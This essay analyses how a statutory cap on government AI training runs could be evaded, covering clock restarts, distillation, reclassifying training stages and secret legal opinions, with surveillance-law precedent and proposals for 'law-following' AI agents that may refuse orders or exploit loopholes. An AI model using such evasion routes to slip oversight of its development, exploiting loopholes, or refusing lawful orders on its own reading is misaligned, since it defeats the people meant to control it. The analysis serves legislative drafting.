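On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity" may develop a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That definition would include most of what people mean by AGI.

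The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the text repeats the summary's phrase, executive lawyers will be able to argue that it does not cover a government project. The Supreme Court generally presumes that "person" in a statute does not include the government, and in 2019 it applied that presumption to the Postal Service. "Entity" is broader, but naming federal agencies would be a surer way to bind a government project.

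In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

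*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage that applies the pledge to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. The trigger is also vague, and Anthropic decides which of its models meet it, much as presidents decide which of their operations are hostilities.

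These proposals mainly address private companies, but the idea of a government project is not new. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, supported by multiyear contracts with leading AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman (October 2026), calls for the government to take over the companies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes such control, and Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

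### A 60-day limit on training

An invented clause, modeled on section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution, shows how lawyers might narrow a law on such a project:

> *Illustration only:* No federal training run above 10^26 operations may continue past 60 days without authorization from Congress.

A training run is the process, often lasting weeks or months, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A government data center performing 10^20 useful operations per second would reach 10^26 operations on the twelfth day. If the 60 days start when training starts, the project must stop at about 5.2 × 10^26 operations. If they start when the total passes the 10^26 limit, the project can run until day 72 and reach about 6.2 × 10^26. Congress would need to choose a starting point, as it did in section 5(b).

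Even so, the numerical limit would rule out some familiar arguments. A lawyer whose client had exceeded a fixed total would get no help from Koh's argument that an operation is too limited to count, or from OLC's reliance on what the president expects. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations is above the limit even if officials expect the model to be harmless.

A lawyer could more easily argue that the work is not a "training run". After the first long run, developers usually improve a model through further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for doing tasks well. Officials might call these stages testing or refinement. The FRONTIER Act covers much of this work by counting "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". But those words do not clearly cover the computing that other models use to write training data, or that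 AI agents use to do the project's research. An agency could shift work into those activities to keep its official computing total low.

The agency might also stop on day 59, save the model, and begin a "new" run two days later. Under the reasoning used for intermittent hostilities, it would get another 60 days, and its computers would be idle for only one day in every 60. A running total is a good defense because a pause cannot reduce it. If the total carries over with the model from one run to the next, the second run is above the limit from the start. Congress would also have to count the days cumulatively across runs, or the 60-day clock would still restart.

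The agency could also start over more subtly by training a new model on the old model's answers, which is called distillation and can take far less computing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would extend to later models trained largely on the outputs of a suspended one, but its definition of a frontier model does not count the computing used to produce those outputs. The bill would also bar the secretary from repeating a provisional order against substantially similar work unless the facts have materially changed. That rule protects companies from the government, but Congress could use the same rule to stop an agency from restarting a clock.

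Even if the statute counts operations, the executive branch could still claim that Congress authorized the run by paying for it, as Moss argued about Kosovo. A large AGI project would need money every year, and some of it would probably be in classified budgets that few members study. Congress could require any authorization to mention the clause by name. The FRONTIER Act limits the executive this way, since no other law would authorize officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law "expressly refers to this section". However, under Moss's reasoning, a later spending law could override such a requirement if Congress's intent was clear enough.

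A numerical limit also doesn't rule out the claim that the president's power to defend the country overrides the statute. If intelligence agencies reported that a rival was weeks away from AGI, OLC might conclude that Congress could not enforce a deadline in that emergency. This argument would be weaker than it is for troops under attack, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, and building a new military system is closer to that than to commanding forces in battle. Truman lost in *Youngstown* even though he argued that weapons production for the Korean War depended on steel from the mills he had seized.

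Congress has set a numerical limit on weapons research before. In 1993 it barred the Energy Department from research that could lead to the production of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. The George W. Bush administration wanted to do that research and asked Congress to repeal the ban, which Congress did in 2003. This is only one example, and nobody urgently needed the weapon, but it suggests that a president may ask for a change in the law when the limit is clear and Congress controls the budget for the work.

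A computing threshold can also go out of date. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and warned that developers may eventually need less computing to train dangerous models. LawAI, a legal research organization, recommends using computing thresholds as a first filter and adding other tools, such as tests of what a model can do. Those tests would track the danger more closely, but lawyers would have more room to dispute them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it. If Congress gave a presidential appointee the same power over a government project, the appointee could raise the threshold above the amount of computing planned for the next training run.

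### What happened to surveillance law

The closest precedent for a secret government technology program that faced a statutory limit is Stellar Wind, the surveillance program that began after September 11, 2001. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress wrote that FISA and the criminal wiretap laws were the "exclusive means" for such surveillance. It also let the president conduct this surveillance without court orders for 15 days after Congress declared war.

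On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without court orders and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. John Yoo, the only OLC lawyer who knew about the program, did not write the office's first opinion on it until November 2. He reasoned that FISA gave the government a "safe harbor" and did not forbid other surveillance, because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to restrict the president's national security powers. Five inspectors general reviewed the program in 2009 and noted that Yoo had discussed neither *Youngstown* nor the 15-day wartime provision.

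Few people could have pointed out those omissions at the time. The White House would not let even the NSA's lawyers read the opinion. After Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith examined his work and found serious problems, which led to the threatened resignations of March 2004. Goldsmith wrote a replacement that May. He argued that Congress's September 2001 authorization of force, which did not mention surveillance, also authorized the interception of al-Qaeda's communications.

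The public learned of the program from The New York Times in December 2005. By early 2007 the government had placed its main parts under FISA court orders. In 2008 Congress allowed much of the surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and provided that only an express statute could create another exception to FISA. In January 2009 OLC disavowed the claim that FISA was not worded clearly enough to restrict the president.

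OLC deserves some credit, because its lawyers found Yoo's errors before any newspaper did. But that took more than two years and a change of staff, and the new opinion still allowed much of the program to continue. Stellar Wind also shows that a numerical limit gives little protection if a lawyer decides in secret that the whole statute does not bind the president. A number makes it harder to argue about the meaning of a word, but Yoo avoided FISA's clear 15-day limit by writing a secret opinion that did not mention it.

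### Who else could decide

Congress could name someone other than OLC to interpret the limits. The candidates differ in their access to information and their power to act on it.

| Interpreter | Access to secret records | Can the president overrule or punish it? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC | Whatever officials provide | Yes | Only if the president follows its advice |
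| Independent commission | Whatever Congress guarantees | Yes, on questions of law, under Executive Order 14215 | If Congress grants the power |
| Inspector general | Usually broad | Yes, by dismissal | No, but it can report a violation |
| Congressional committee | Depends on executive cooperation | No | Not without a new law |
| Federal court | Only in a lawsuit, and subject to secrecy claims | No | Yes |
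| Contractor | Its own part of the work | It can lose contracts | It can refuse to do its part |

Executive Order 14215 makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General controlling for independent regulatory agencies as well as ordinary departments. A commission assigned to interpret the statute could therefore have to accept OLC's definition of a training run, even if it had its own staff and fixed-term members whom the president could not easily fire.

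Congress could make the commission's interpretation binding by statute, and a statute overrides a conflicting executive order. The president's lawyers would probably reply that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and that Congress cannot give part of it to officials who may disagree with him. The dispute would then be about the Constitution again, and OLC would be advising one of the parties.

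The order covers opinions on law, so it would not require anyone to accept a false count of operations. Congress could therefore give an inspector general the narrower job of measuring the computing and reporting the total. Evaluators embedded at a contractor, as Amodei proposes for AI companies, could check the figures. But the inspector general would need access from the first day. The NSA's inspector general learned of Stellar Wind about ten months after it began, and Congress had to order the full review in 2008. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

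Congress could keep more of the decision for itself. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee with members from both houses. Such a committee could question officials and publicize its reading of the law, but under *Chadha* it could not order a project to stop.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the lawyer O'Keefe (2026) proposes a plan that avoids this difficulty. Congress would ban the government from using advanced AI in certain sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a particular system in one of these areas, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards and its permitted users, and Congress would have to approve it by ordinary law. Employees and suppliers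 who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe would also create an office of technical experts inside Congress, with separate staff for each party, so that members would not have to rely on the executive for information.

This plan has an advantage over a 60-day clock because the system stays off until Congress acts. The president has no clock to restart and no initial period without approval to misread as permission. Lawyers could still argue about whether a use falls into a sensitive area. O'Keefe would also let agencies develop and test systems without approval, so the plan would not stop a large training run unless Congress added training to the ban. He acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might also block useful systems.

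*What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) examines OLC's 2026 opinion on executive privilege for private advisers. The opinion could make it harder for any committee to learn what a government AGI project is doing, because such a project would almost certainly depend on advice from AI company executives. If a president discussed with one of them how to keep a run under the legal limit, the opinion would give the White House a reason to withhold that conversation from Congress. Privilege would not cover the computing records themselves, so a duty to report them regularly would be more useful to Congress than the right to ask about conversations.

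### Contractors and "any lawful use"

A contractor with its own lawyers can disagree with OLC and refuse to work. The telephone company Qwest refused when the NSA asked for customer records after September 11, because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal without a court order. Other companies cooperated, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations. Such liability would give a contractor a reason to get its own legal advice, but a promise of immunity would weaken that reason.

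The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed what can follow such a refusal. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Goodwin and Salem's *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (2026), the Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. O'Keefe notes that the wider debate is partly about what contract terms permitting "any lawful use" allow, and who decides.

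If a supplier's contract permits any lawful use, the government will say that its own lawyers decide what is lawful, and a supplier who disagrees with OLC may be in breach. If the contract names forbidden uses, the supplier can refuse them even after OLC has approved them. For the illustrative clause, a contractor would do better to promise to stop training at a stated number of operations than to promise to obey the law on training runs.

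On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute over the designation. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* points out that this win was only preliminary. On June 5 Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to an account from Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations reads one of its clauses as an attempt to limit suppliers' freedom to interrupt or alter their models during national security work. A president can respond to losing a dispute with a contractor by writing stricter terms into later contracts.

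Contractors also lack democratic authority. Goodwin and Salem warn that dependence on private AI moves policy out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts, with no public input. Contractors may also see too little to judge. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid a company to keep data about how officials use its system. A company that trains the model itself would see more than one that only supplies it, because it would know how much computing it had used.

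### Whose reading an AI agent should obey

AI agents might do much of the project's work, including starting and supervising training runs. In O'Keefe's account, its own staff partly restrain the executive branch, since they have a duty to obey the law and can be prosecuted for breaking it. An AI system would not be deterred by the threat of prosecution and might obey any order. He and other legal scholars have therefore proposed that developers design government AI systems to refuse illegal instructions, an approach they call "law-following AI".

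That requires someone to choose whose view of the law the system follows. If it follows OLC, it offers no protection against a bad OLC opinion. An agent built that way in 2025 would have treated the boat strikes as lawful. If it follows its own reading of the law, the company that trained it gains a hidden influence over the law, and the system might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which is sensible in fields with many rulings, but it would have very few war powers rulings to learn from.

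Who interprets the statute matters less when its limits are measurable. An AI agent could check the operation count, the date and the list of authorizations from Congress against the statute, and decline to continue an unauthorized run past a 60-day limit. Where the law was unclear, designers could have the agent pause and notify an inspector general instead of deciding for itself. Executive Order 14215 binds employees, including the people who configure the agent, but not the agent itself. Those people could lawfully build in the pause only if the president's lawyers allowed it or Congress required it.

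Obeying the law is also not enough if the law has gaps. O'Keefe warns that clever AI systems will be good at finding loopholes, and that a law-following system can use them because they are legal by definition. The same ability would help a government lawyer who wanted reasons why the statute did not cover a run. O'Keefe proposes that Congress judge the character of each system before approving it, somewhat as the Senate judges nominees.

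### Where the comparison with war powers may fail

AI companies are much more likely to get a court to hear their case than most people who object to a war. The members of Congress who sued over Kosovo lacked standing, but a company that loses contracts can usually show a concrete injury. The FRONTIER Act would make suing easier still. Officials, "including the President", could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency procedure, and a company could sue over a restriction imposed any other way.

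Judicial review helps mainly when the government acts against a company. If the government seized a company's computers for its project, the owner could sue, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. But a contractor earning billions from an unlawful training run would have no reason to sue, and someone who merely feared the resulting system might not have standing. Congress could partly address this by authorizing particular people to sue, though they would still need a concrete injury.

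OLC would also have less history to cite, because its war powers opinions draw on two centuries of military operations and no president has built an AGI. Early opinions would therefore matter a lot, since later lawyers would treat them as precedent, as they did with Dellinger's letter on Haiti. Congress could also object before a practice developed.

OLC would have a harder time justifying an emergency exception for a training run than for a war, because a training run is easier to stop. Koffsky's best example of an unconstitutional deadline was one that would force a president to abandon troops in the middle of an evacuation. An agency can save a model, switch off the computers and resume later from the same point. It may lose time to a rival, which could be serious, but pausing would not leave anyone under fire.

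Outside review would also be less useful for an AGI project than for a war. Congress could vote on Iran because everyone knew about the fighting, but a training run can take place inside a classified building. If the finished system is dangerous, a later ruling that the training was illegal may not undo the harm. Stellar Wind operated for more than four years before the public heard of it, while the data center in the example above would reach its deadline in 72 days at most.
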